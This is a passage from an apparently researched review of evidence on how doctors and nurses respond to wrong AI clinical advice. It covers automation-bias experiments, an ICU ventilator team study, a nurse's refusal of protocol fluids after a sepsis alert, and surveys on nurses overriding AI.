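The closest evidence concerns doctors who had reason to object to a nurse. Participants in both the Pian-Smith and the Raemer workshops were less likely to speak up to a circulating nurse, who supports an operation from outside the sterile area. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* takes this as a sign that they did not appreciate the nurse's role. Whatever the reason, seniority did not make these doctors outspoken. An Imperial doctor who held firm might likewise have thought the nurse wrong without explaining why. On a real ward, the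 nurse would learn nothing from such a disagreement.

Suppose a doctor telephones an intensive care nurse and says the AI recommends 0.75 micrograms of noradrenaline for the 84-year-old woman with the urinary infection. In some ways the nurse is better placed than Hofling's nurses were. She handles noradrenaline regularly, knows the patient, and usually has colleagues nearby, much as in Rank and Jacobson's version. But she can't check the AI's reasoning, just as Hofling's nurses couldn't check what Astroten was for. Many of Hofling's nurses assumed the doctor knew something they didn't, and a nurse today could assume the same of the doctor and the AI together. A doctor who is only passing on a recommendation may also feel less responsible for it than one who chose the dose.

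A direct test would reverse the roles at Imperial. An actor would play the doctor, and working nurses would be the participants. The doctor would order every nurse to give the same overdose, presenting it to half as his own decision and to the other half as the AI's recommendation. The difference between the groups would show how much the AI adds to the doctor's authority. If half of the nurses obeyed the doctor's own order, as half of Delaloye's teams did, reliably detecting a rise to 65% in the AI group would require about 170 nurses in each group.

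## Experiments with wrong AI advice and no nurse in the room

In most research on wrong AI advice, a clinician reads a case on a screen, sees an AI's recommendation and gives an answer, with no colleague there to argue. These experiments show how much the advice influences people by itself. They also help to judge whether the Imperial doctors, who would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, were typical. In most of the experiments, wrong advice misled people more often than it did at Imperial, though the errors were usually harder to see.

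### Nurses and nursing students

The largest experiment on nursing comes from Ohio State University and is reported in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025). It tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses on the cases of 10 historical patients. The participants saw each patient's vital signs and laboratory results, and rated from 0 to 10 how concerned they were that the patient would soon need emergency care. Depending on the experimental condition, they had no AI help, an AI prediction of the percentage risk of an emergency, AI annotations of the relevant data, or both the prediction and the annotations.

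The algorithm's predictions ranged from nearly right to badly misleading, depending on the patient. Accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, while the most misleading ones worsened it by more than 100%, according to Ohio State University's press release *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025).

A fall of more than 100% makes sense only on a scale that can drop below zero. Participants did well if they rated emergency patients high and the others low, so one such scale is the emergency rating minus the rating for the others. Suppose a student working without AI gives emergencies an average of 7 and stable patients an average of 4. If misleading predictions change her averages to 4 for emergencies and 5 for stable patients, the gap falls from 3 to −1, meaning she is now more worried about the stable patients than the emergencies.

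The annotations made very little difference. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and participants tended to follow it even when the annotated data did not support it.

Only 12 of the 462 participants were licensed nurses, so this is mainly a finding about students. Participants rated their concern but did not choose a treatment, so a student whose rating drops from 8 to 5 might still call a doctor.

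Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, asked 223 physicians and nurses to judge from pictures of wounds whether the skin showed maceration, the softening caused by too much moisture. Participants first made judgements without AI. In a second phase, they saw recommendations, some right and some wrong, from a convolutional neural network, a type of image-recognition software. The analysis covers 1,338 decisions, six per person.

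The odds of a correct decision were ten times as high with a right recommendation as with a wrong one. The abstract's phrase "ten times more likely" overstates this. If staff were right 40% of the time with wrong advice (odds of about 0.67), ten times those odds would mean being right 87% of the time with right advice, a little more than twice as often. The effect is still very large. Adding AI made no clear difference overall, because the gains from right advice offset the losses from wrong advice.

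Neither profession nor stated trust in AI had a significant effect on accuracy, so these results do not suggest that nurses defer to AI more readily than doctors do. Staff with longer work experience were more accurate. The odds ratio was 1.89, which would raise the same 40% to about 56%. This ratio is for accuracy in general, so it does not show that experienced staff were better at resisting wrong advice.

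Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, nevertheless uses the 1.89 as evidence of exactly that. Tajima wanted to estimate how accurate an AI must be before nurses can use it safely. For want of suitable data on nurses, the model relies on experiments in which 3,502 lay people guessed the outcome of speed dates. Its main equation is:

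error = reliance × (1 − AI accuracy)

In this model, an inexperienced nurse with a complex task needs an AI that is right at least 89% of the time to keep her error rate below 10%. The equation assumes that she makes no mistakes of her own and follows wrong advice as readily as right advice, but the Imperial doctors could tell right advice from wrong fairly well. Tajima presents the thresholds as illustrations, and they are more useful for showing how little has been measured in nurses.

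### Doctors and ChatGPT's mistakes

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT using GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. The trial's registry entry, *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the planned errors as subtle but clinically significant.

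Blinded reviewers scored the doctors' reasoning. Doctors who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those who received flawed ones averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed-recommendation group.

These averages understate the effect of a single error, because half of the cases in the flawed group contained none. If both groups did equally well on the clean cases, the overall gap of 14.4 points in first-choice diagnosis implies a gap of about 29 points on the three flawed cases. Doctors would then have been right in about 62% of those cases. Consulting ChatGPT was also optional, and about 70% of participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial. If the flawed advice had no effect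 on doctors who did not consult ChatGPT, those who read the advice were right in only about half of the flawed cases.

Some of that loss comes from missing the help that correct advice would have given, rather than from harm caused by the errors. The comparison group had correct advice from ChatGPT, and no group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show how the misled doctors would have done alone.

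The result also weakens the suggestion that a short briefing would have kept the two Imperial doctors from changing their answers. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training, but wrong advice misled many of them. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

### Mistakes that doctors would have made anyway

A doctor can give the same wrong diagnosis as an AI without having followed it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) allowed for this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. In April and May 2025, 13 family doctors from the Madrid region each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, played by GPT-4o. A commercial assistant from Medsys AI, which also ran on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, listened in and suggested diagnoses. It produced suggestions in all 260 consultations,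 but the doctors saw them in only 140, chosen at random.

The researchers picked difficult cases and planted no errors. The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations. Doctors' first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they could see it, and in 19 of 47 (40%) when it was hidden.

Without the hidden suggestions, the experiment would have shown doctors following wrong advice 57% of the time, but most of that was probably ordinary error on hard cases. The adjusted difference between visible and hidden advice was 17 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so the effect of seeing the advice could be zero or large. Detecting a true difference between 57% and 40% with 80% power would have required about 140 consultations with wrong advice in each condition, nearly three times as many as the researchers had.

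The assistant helped overall. Doctors who could see its suggestions included the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations, compared with 65% for those who couldn't. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, so an independent repeat would be useful. Newer models would probably be wrong less often than GPT-4o was on these cases, but that would not show how doctors respond when the advice is wrong.

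### Intensive care doctors who adapted weak advice

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest in subject to Imperial's. Between October and December 2025, 228 critical care physicians in the United States chose fluids and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. They worked online and took a median of 106 seconds per decision. The researchers based the cases on real patients' records and picked complicated ones, such as those of patients with heart failure who had already received a lot of fluid.

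The advice came from the team's own model, which was trained on the records of 21,065 patients. For each new patient, it found the 100 most similar past cases and recommended the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. In records of 6,928 other patients, the model's choices looked better overall than those of the original doctors, but this advantage disappeared in several kinds of complicated case. The wrong advice in the experiment therefore consisted of real mistakes made by a working model, a kind of error the Imperial doctors never saw.

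Five sepsis specialists, who did not see the AI's output, had rated every possible treatment for every case on a scale of 1 to 7. A decision counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that patient. The researchers randomly gave each doctor one of three displays: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. Every doctor also made one decision without AI.

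| What the doctor saw | Optimal decisions | Optimal if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself, so they did not follow it blindly. But doctors working alone also did better than the AI. The fair test of whether the advice helped compares doctors who saw it with doctors working alone (56.3% against 47.1%). That difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.077). The advantage was smaller still in the preregistered analysis, which used the full 7-point ratings (odds ratio 1.22, confidence interval 0.89 to 1.67).

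Sivaraman and colleagues attribute the good results under poor advice to what they call advice adaptation. They arranged the main treatments on a grid, with four levels of fluid management and three levels of vasopressor treatment. A plan is "adjacent" to the AI's if it matches on one treatment and differs by one step on the other. For example, if the AI recommends stopping fluids and weaning the patient off all vasopressors, a doctor who stops the fluids but keeps one vasopressor running has chosen an adjacent plan.

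With poor advice, the share of adjacent plans rose from 25.5% among unaided doctors to 38.8%, and adjacent plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans further away. With good advice, the share fell from 48.7% to 21.3%. The researchers infer that doctors adjusted according to how good the advice was.

Part of this pattern could arise more simply, if every doctor moved one step towards the AI's plan regardless of its quality. When the advice was good, nearly half of the unaided doctors were already one step away, so a further step would take them onto the AI's plan and out of the adjacent group. When the advice was poor, most started further away, and one step would bring some of them into the adjacent group. If so, use of the AI's exact plan should have risen more when the advice was good. The researchers found no significant difference, which counts against this explanation without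 ruling it out. They also added this analysis after collecting the data.

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive care clinicians use recommendations from the AI Clinician on real patient cases. Some ignored the system, some relied on it, and others followed one part of a recommendation while rejecting or delaying another.

Moving partway towards the AI's recommendation made up for poor advice in the American cases, but it works well only if the best treatment is close to that recommendation. The same habit could hurt the 84-year-old woman at Imperial. A doctor who starts at the safe noradrenaline dose of 0.09 and moves just a tenth of the way towards the AI's 0.75 ends up at about 0.16, an increase of nearly three-quarters.

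### How the Imperial doctors compare

Radiologists have done much worse than either group of intensive care doctors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

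The studies measure different things, but most of their results fit a common scale, the share of people whom the advice turned from a decision they would otherwise have got right:

share turned = 1 − (share who avoid the error with the advice / share who avoid it without)

| Experiment | Avoid the error without the wrong advice | Avoid it with the advice | Share turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% | 75% |
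| Mammograms, very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% | 45% |
| Written cases with ChatGPT | 90.5% | about 62% | about 32% |
| Simulated consultations | 59.6% | 43.1% | 28% |
| Complex sepsis cases, one recommendation | 92.0% | 73.2% | 20% |
| Imperial, unsafe doses | about 100% (assumed) | 83% | about 17% |

The calculation assumes that advice never moved anyone in the opposite direction. The figures for mammograms and ChatGPT compare wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so they probably overstate the effect of wrong advice. In the sepsis row, "the error" means choosing exactly what the AI recommended, which was sometimes a good plan. In the Imperial row, it means letting the machine's dose run, which is a smaller step than prescribing it.

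The samples are too small to rank groups in neighbouring rows of the table, but the Imperial doctors resisted wrong advice at least as well as any other group and much better than the radiologists. Their stopping rate seems to be at the favourable end of the range, so it would be a poor guide to how doctors in general handle AI errors.

### Why the results differ

The size of the error probably explains much of the gap, though no experiment here varied it while keeping everything else the same. The share of doctors who make an error without seeing the AI's advice is a rough measure of how tempting that error is. In Madrid, 40% of doctors made the error when the suggestion was hidden. In the sepsis cases, 8% of unaided doctors chose the plan that the AI would have recommended. At Imperial, hardly any doctor would have chosen a noradrenaline dose of 0.75 for the 84-year-old woman without the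 AI. The share of doctors swayed by the wrong advice falls in the same order, from 28% to 20% to 17%, but three results from three different tasks are only suggestive.

The Imperial doctors also had to name their own doses before they saw the AI's. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics (DBMI), describes a related experiment that Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool, and those who saw its answer before forming their own deferred to it more. Even doctors did this, especially when a fluent explanation from a language model came first. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that the findings favour systems that make users commit to a first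 hypothesis.

Giving an answer before seeing the AI's advice doesn't guarantee that people will resist it when it is wrong. Kücking and colleagues' participants first made their judgements without AI, and the recommendations still moved them strongly. But they made those judgements in a separate baseline phase, so they may not have had a fresh answer to defend. The American sepsis doctors gave no first answer and resisted about as well as the Imperial doctors. Even so, a hospital system that displays a dose as soon as the doctor opens the chart would remove the chance to decide on a dose first, a protection that every Imperial doctor had.

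Expertise matters in most of the studies that can test for it. In the dermatology experiment, wrong advice with a language model's explanation lowered lay people's accuracy by about 21%. The doctors' accuracy held steady, and medical students were misled by wrong advice more than the doctors were. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading AI explanations made 111 medical students less accurate, while correct ones brought no significant gain. For wounds, Kücking (2024) found that non-specialists had the most to gain from the system but were also the most susceptible to automation bias, which is a problem for hospitals.

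The expertise that matters is probably expertise in the task itself. Among the American sepsis doctors, 78% rated themselves experts in treating sepsis and 92% had worked in intensive care for more than five years. The Imperial sample included many juniors, who did about as well as the seniors. A few months in intensive care may be enough to catch errors as large as a tenfold overdose. Subtler errors might show a difference between juniors and seniors, as the mammograms did among radiologists.

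Results on how to display AI advice seem to conflict. At Ohio State, a single prominent prediction outweighed everything else on the screen. In the sepsis experiment, a single recommendation led to better decisions than a list of options to avoid, although the researchers had expected less direct advice to protect doctors' independence. HospiMedica's account of the dermatology study is consistent with the sepsis result, since clinicians did best when they saw only the AI's prediction, with no explanation.

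The difference may depend on what the reader already knows. An experienced doctor can compare one recommendation with her own plan, while a list gives her more to decipher. One sepsis doctor found it frustrating to get opposing recommendations "with similar confidence". Another wrote after the cases that the AI had made them think longer about the patient because it felt as if someone was watching. A student with no firm plan has less to compare a recommendation with, and may adopt it. Nobody has tested this by giving students and specialists the same displays for the same patients.

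### A second opinion beside the AI's

Very few experiments give participants another person's view alongside the AI's. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, from the Imperial team, treated human peers and AI as alternative sources of advice. The best evidence on combining the two comes from research with lay people and film reviews.

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) ran three experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants read film reviews and decided whether each was positive or negative. An AI model gave its verdict, and some participants also saw another reader's verdict. In the first experiment, with 428 people, the researchers varied how often that reader agreed with the AI.

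The second opinion made participants less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong (over-reliance) but more likely to reject it when it was right (under-reliance). Both effects were stronger when the other reader disagreed with the AI more often. Participants took longer and felt surer of their correct decisions, but their accuracy did not change significantly.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the AI is right on 80 of 100 reviews. Without a second opinion, people wrongly follow it on 12 of the 20 it gets wrong and wrongly reject it on 8 of the 80 it gets right, which makes 20 mistakes. With a second opinion, they follow it on 8 of the 20 and reject it on 12 of the 80. Over-reliance has fallen from 60% to 40% and under-reliance has risen from 10% to 15%, but the total is still 20 mistakes. When an AI is usually right, a small rise in the rate of under-reliance can add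 as many mistakes as a large fall in the rate of over-reliance removes.

In the second experiment, with 516 people, some participants were told that the second opinion came from another AI model. The results were much the same, so the opinion's content mattered more than its supposed source. If that holds in hospitals, a nurse's objection should work mainly through its content. The Imperial nurse's arguments contained nothing about the patient, which may be one reason why so few doctors changed their minds. But the source may matter more in hospitals, because a doctor has to go on working with her nurse, while the participants had no working relationship with the stranger giving a verdict on a film review.

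*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a similar trial with doctors, in which language models provided the second opinion. 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1 (November 2025), and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers derived the ratings and traffic lights from three other language models. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw the benchmark accuracy as well as the second opinion, we can't tell from the trial how much of the gain came from the second opinion.

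In both studies the second opinion could contradict the AI, and it helped when it contradicted bad advice. The Imperial nurse usually sided with the AI. Lu and colleagues' main results don't isolate that situation, because they average over-reliance across all the AI's wrong verdicts, whether or not the other reader agreed with them. A peer who backs the AI's mistake might well increase reliance, even though second opinions reduce it on average.

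The timing also differed. The film reviewers saw both verdicts before they decided, whereas the Imperial nurse spoke only after the doctor had committed to a decision. A patient who arrives convinced by a chatbot, as Columbia DBMI describes, is closer to the first case, because the patient argues for the chatbot's answer before the doctor has formed a view. The dermatology results suggest that doctors are most open to a wrong answer at this point, but Xu and colleagues did not test them with a persuaded patient.

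In Lu and colleagues' third experiment, with 336 people, some participants could ask for a second opinion, while a control group saw none. People who asked at least once relied less on wrong AI advice than comparable people in the control group, without rejecting more of the right advice. This happened only where the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. People who choose to ask may also differ from those who don't.

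The advantage depends on people asking mostly when the AI is wrong, so that they hear fewer mistaken objections to good advice. Doctors at Imperial were somewhat selective, wanting help more often after unsafe recommendations than after safe ones. So a colleague the doctor chooses to call may be more useful than one who objects every time.

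## Intensive care teams observed with AI, and reports from hospital wards

In the experiments described so far, researchers scripted the wrong advice, the pressure from a colleague, or both. Without a script, staff decide for themselves whether and when to object. For *Human-AI teaming*, Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) filmed 180 intensive care doctors and nurses in Zurich as they treated a simulated patient using a self-adjusting ventilator. The researchers then looked at what team members did just before contradicting a colleague.

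### Forty-five teams and a ventilator

The participants were attending their yearly simulation training. The researchers randomly assigned them to 45 teams of four, in which everyone did their real job. Some knew each other, but no team had worked together before. Each team had to diagnose and treat one of three emergencies: a heart attack that had disrupted the heart's electrical signals, severe injuries with air trapped around a lung, or septic shock.

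The ventilator, which the paper calls Autovent, adjusts each breath to measurements such as the patient's oxygen, carbon dioxide and lung mechanics. The researchers call it an AI agent because it controls breathing without waiting for instructions, but it doesn't suggest diagnoses or drugs. Participants had worked with it for nearly three years on average. Staff "consulted the AI" by opening tabs on its screen and looking for patterns in the data, often while adjusting its settings.

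One trained coder, who didn't know the hypotheses, labelled 9,850 events in the videos. The five labels were getting information from a colleague, getting it from the ventilator, reading another device such as a monitor, proposing a diagnosis, and speaking up, which meant voicing doubt about what another team member was saying or doing. In the paper's example, somebody rejects a colleague's diagnosis by pointing out that the ventilator shows very shallow breaths and that one lung sounds wrong. A second coder checked a tenth of the material, and the two agreed well on speaking up (kappa 0.79).

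Two intensive care specialists also scored each team's diagnosis and treatment against a checklist. The researchers then split the teams at the median score into 22 higher-performing and 23 lower-performing teams.

### What came before an objection

The better teams averaged 5.7 objections per 20 minutes, compared with 4.7 in the other teams, but the difference was not significant. They consulted the ventilator slightly less often, though that difference could easily be chance too. The groups differed more clearly in the order of events.

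Bienefeld and colleagues tested the order with lag sequential analysis, which compares how often one behaviour immediately follows another with how often it would do so by chance. For consulting the AI and then speaking up, the usual formulas are:

expected = (number of consultations × number of objections) / all events

z = (observed − expected) / √[expected × (1 − share of consultations) × (1 − share of objections)]

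Suppose a team's video contains 1,000 events, including 200 consultations and 80 objections. By chance, an objection would immediately follow 16 of the consultations. If one follows 25, z is about 2.6. Values above 1.96 or below −1.96 count as statistically significant.

In the higher-performing teams, z was 5.09 for speaking up after consulting the ventilator, and −2.06 for speaking up after getting information from a colleague. In the lower-performing teams, the figures were 0.87 and −1.92. The paper describes the −1.92 as significant, but it falls just short of the researchers' threshold.

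A z-value grows with the number of events, so it doesn't show how large an effect is. The published averages allow a rough reconstruction of the percentages, if the scenarios lasted about equally long in both groups:

| Teams | Objections as a share of all events | Share of ventilator consultations followed by an objection | Share of questions to colleagues followed by an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
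| Higher-performing | about 8% | about 11% | about 7% |
| Lower-performing | about 7% | about 7% | about 5% |

Even in the better teams, only about one in ten looks at the ventilator led to an objection. The pattern is interesting, but weaker than a z-value of 5 suggests.

The calculation also treats the events as independent, although they come from only 45 teams. A few outspoken teams could account for much of the result. Dividing teams at the median adds uncertainty, because two teams with almost the same score can fall into opposite groups.

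### Why the order of events doesn't show cause

Bienefeld and colleagues had expected staff to find it easier to object when they could cite information from a machine, because pointing to a screen risks less embarrassment than offering only an opinion. The results fit this idea, but the researchers say their design cannot establish cause. They assigned people to teams at random, but staff chose when to look at the ventilator.

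A nurse who already doubts the diagnosis may check the ventilator before she says anything. In that case, her doubt caused both the check and the objection, and she might have objected without checking. The patient's condition could also explain both. When air trapped around a lung makes breaths shallower, staff look at the ventilator and question the diagnosis because the patient is getting worse. The ventilator was probably more informative about the injured lung than about the heart attack, but Bienefeld and colleagues do not report separate results for the three emergencies.

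The negative result for colleagues may reflect how conversation works more than it reflects hierarchy. A doctor who asks, "Did he have a slow pulse when you got here?" normally waits for the answer and may then ask something else. Looking at a screen is silent, so the next thing a coder hears could be anything. The two results are also linked arithmetically. Each objection follows only one event, so if more objections than expected come after looking at the ventilator, fewer than expected must come after something else.

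A useful comparison would be how often staff spoke up after looking at an ordinary monitor. If they spoke up just as often after reading a blood pressure, the effect would come from having fresh data, whether or not AI supplied it. The researchers coded looks at the monitor but do not report the z-value for speaking up after them.

It is also unclear whether good teams perform well because they connect the ventilator's data with their doubts, or whether skilled staff are simply better at both. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by hiding the ventilator's data from half the teams.

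### Whether the AI was ever wrong

The paper describes no wrong advice from the ventilator, planted or accidental. The teams could also have reached the right diagnosis without it. They directed their objections at colleagues, often on the basis of the ventilator's data. The study therefore provides no evidence about whether intensive care staff would defer to incorrect AI advice or challenge it.

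Speaking up this way was useful because the data were reliable. If an AI's information is wrong, a colleague who feels safer quoting it will spread the error more confidently. Bienefeld and colleagues raise the related concern that people might "hide behind the technology" and stop voicing equally valid doubts of their own. A nurse who can see that a patient looks worse may say nothing if the screen shows no change.

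### The case for rehearsing with a fallible AI

Shaikh and Eppich argue that simulation centres should train and study people and AI systems as teams. They open with an imagined operation in 2030, in which an AI system suggests a course of action and some of the surgical team disagree. Staff rarely rehearse this kind of disagreement, because simulation centres mostly use AI to write scenarios or analyse performance rather than to take part in the simulation.

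Their main concern about communication is that people question and challenge an AI system less than they would a colleague. They cite research in which people working with AI kept to short exchanges about the task, without the fuller discussion found in good human teams. Crucial information in an AI system may never come up because nobody asks for it. Staff therefore need practice in getting information from the system, judging it, and deciding whether to use it.

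The evidence for this is thin. The cited research is an earlier study by Shaikh and a co-author on creative work under time pressure, which is very different from resuscitating a patient. In Zurich, staff consulted the ventilator about as often as they asked each other for information, and this led to new diagnoses and objections more often in the better teams. But nobody could question the ventilator about its reasoning, so the Zurich study doesn't show how thoroughly staff would question a system that could answer.

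Shaikh and Eppich recommend deliberately exposing clinicians to AI errors, observing how their trust changes, and training them to override bad recommendations without rejecting useful ones. Instructors would then ask participants how they had responded when the AI was wrong. For example, an instructor could ask the Zurich teams which readings they had checked before accepting a diagnosis.

A course in which the AI is always wrong would teach trainees to reject all its advice. They also need to be given good advice, and instructors need to mark them down for blocking it.

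Shaikh and Eppich want instructors to explain the AI's role and known limitations before a scenario starts. This is sensible for training, but in research it would have the same drawback as the Imperial briefing, which gave doctors a reason to distrust the tool.

In the article, Shaikh and Eppich argue for a research programme and report no new data. They accept that nobody yet knows whether such training changes what clinicians do on the ward, and they call for studies that follow trainees into practice. They say little about colleagues who repeat the AI's advice, although many nurses may encounter it that way.

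### From a screen to an order

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, published in February 2026, describes how a sepsis alert became an order and the nurse Adam Hart refused to give fluids. Hart, a nurse for 14 years at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department a few years ago when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. He was still listening to the ambulance crew's report when the hospital's electronic system flagged her for possible sepsis.

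The charge nurse told Hart to take the woman to a room, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, the hospital's standard protocol for a sepsis flag. When Hart examined her, he found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, which meant her kidneys could not clear extra fluid properly. He warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument changed the treatment.

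The machine's output became more forceful at each step, although nobody learned anything more about the patient. The flag was only a warning that she might have sepsis. The protocol prescribed a treatment that suits most patients with sepsis, and the charge nurse then ordered it for this patient. By the time Hart objected, he was disobeying a superior as well as questioning a prediction.

The sepsis flag may have been right. The woman had low blood pressure, a common sign of sepsis, and the published accounts do not give her final diagnosis. Hart objected to the fluids, not to the diagnosis. A more accurate alert would not have helped if the protocol still prescribed a large volume of fluid for someone on dialysis. The hospital could have prevented the dispute more simply by requiring staff to check for kidney failure before starting fluids.

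The accounts also disagree about what happened next. According to Scientific American, the doctor ordered dopamine instead of fluids. Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), based on an earlier Associated Press report, reports that the patient received a slow infusion of fluids. Both could be partly right, since staff give dopamine as a slow infusion. But the difference matters to the lesson, because the doctor rejected the protocol's treatment in the first version and only slowed it down in the second.

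It is also unclear how far the case involved AI. Scientific American attributes the alert to the hospital's AI system, while Euronews refers to its "computer system". Some sepsis alerts use simple rules about temperature, pulse and blood pressure rather than machine learning. The AI Incident Database's entry, *Incident 1374*, says only that AI "purportedly" generated the alert. It lists the developer as unknown and counts a single report, so it is not independent confirmation.

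Both news accounts appear to rest on Hart's recollection, and neither includes the charge nurse's side. The hospital told Scientific American that it could not discuss a specific case, but said that AI supports its staff's judgement and does not replace it. We don't know whether the fluids would have harmed the woman. The case is good evidence that an alert can become an order in this way, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

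Intensive care also differs from the emergency department, where staff often have to start treatment before anyone has fully examined the patient, and protocols exist to save time. Intensive care nurses usually know their patients' histories, so a dialysis catheter would rarely surprise them. But their patients have less margin for error, and the nurses receive many more alerts.

In the same article, Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimates that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false alarms. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to assess every alert, which takes nurses away from patients they already know to be at high risk. Mitchell can disagree with an alert only after checking it. Kaiser Permanente told the magazine that it tests its systems rigorously and leaves decisions to the care team.

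### Who speaks for the machine

At Imperial, the nurse usually spoke for the AI and the doctor resisted. The roles in Henderson were almost the reverse. In Zurich, the person objecting was often the one who had the machine's data.

| | Imperial script, after the doctor blocks the dose | Hart's case | Zurich teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses the machine's output in the argument | Bedside nurse | Charge nurse | Often the person objecting |
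| Who resists | Doctor | Bedside nurse | Sometimes the colleague whose view is in doubt |
| Rank of the person resisting | Higher | Lower | Varies |
| Possible consequence of resisting | An awkward conversation | Conflict with a superior | Disagreement in a training session |

In the Imperial script, the nurse argues about a dose without ever mentioning the patient's condition. This seems odd, but Hart's account makes it look more realistic. Hart says the charge nurse relied on the alert and the protocol, and didn't answer his point about the kidneys. People who defend a machine's recommendation may often argue in general terms because they don't know why the machine made it.

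Although Hart had the better clinical argument, he couldn't decide the patient's treatment. He could refuse to give the fluids himself, but the charge nurse could presumably have asked someone else. The treatment changed because a doctor happened to be within earshot.

Researchers could test each step separately by giving working nurses a simulated patient like Hart's. Some would see only the sepsis flag, others would see the flag and the protocol, and the rest would see both and get an order from an actor playing the charge nurse. If nurses questioned the fluids unless ordered to give them, better explanations on the screen would help little. If most started the fluids after seeing the flag alone, automation bias would be the more likely problem.

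### Whether nurses feel able to override AI

Surveys give some idea of how many nurses would feel able to do what Hart did. Black Book Research, a market-research firm, polled 202 nurses in August 2026, and only 38% felt safe overriding AI, according to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*. Even if the 202 were a random sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 45%. The other 62% did not necessarily feel unsafe, since some may have had no view.

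The poll suggests that nurses worry about their managers as well as the AI. Of respondents, 56% said that managers treat AI output as objective even when it lacks context, and 58% said they spend more time explaining their decisions to managers and other staff. A third said they were less willing to report a near miss. If nurses don't report near misses, hospitals will not learn of some cases like Hart's.

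National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the United States, surveyed more than 2,300 of its members in early 2024. In hospitals where AI generated assessments such as pain scores, 29% of nurses said they could not change them. In hospitals that used scores to predict a patient's risk or outcome, 40% said they could not change the score. *AI is making nurses second-guess their expertise*, by Nogueira and Gleason, cites the survey and claims that most nurses "can't override the algorithm", but neither figure is a majority.

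A nurse can still act on her own judgement when she can't change a score. Hart didn't need to delete the sepsis flag to refuse the fluids. But a score that nobody can correct may still do harm, because the next nurse or doctor will see it without knowing that a colleague disagreed.

The union has a stake in the survey results. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports on its opposition to hospital AI in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, and the union calls for an immediate pause in the technology's use in its press release on the survey. Members who had bad experiences with AI may also have been more likely to answer.

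University researchers in Romania asked about intentions instead of permission. For *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 nurses at one large hospital between January and March 2025. Nurses rated how likely they would be to override, dismiss or modify an AI recommendation in eight situations, and their ratings were added to give a score from 8 to 40. The survey also covered alert fatigue, the tendency to stop responding after too many alerts. Nurses with little alert fatigue averaged 9.4, and those with the most averaged 18.9. Both averages are below the midpoint of 24, so even the most fatigued nurses leaned, on average, towards not overriding.

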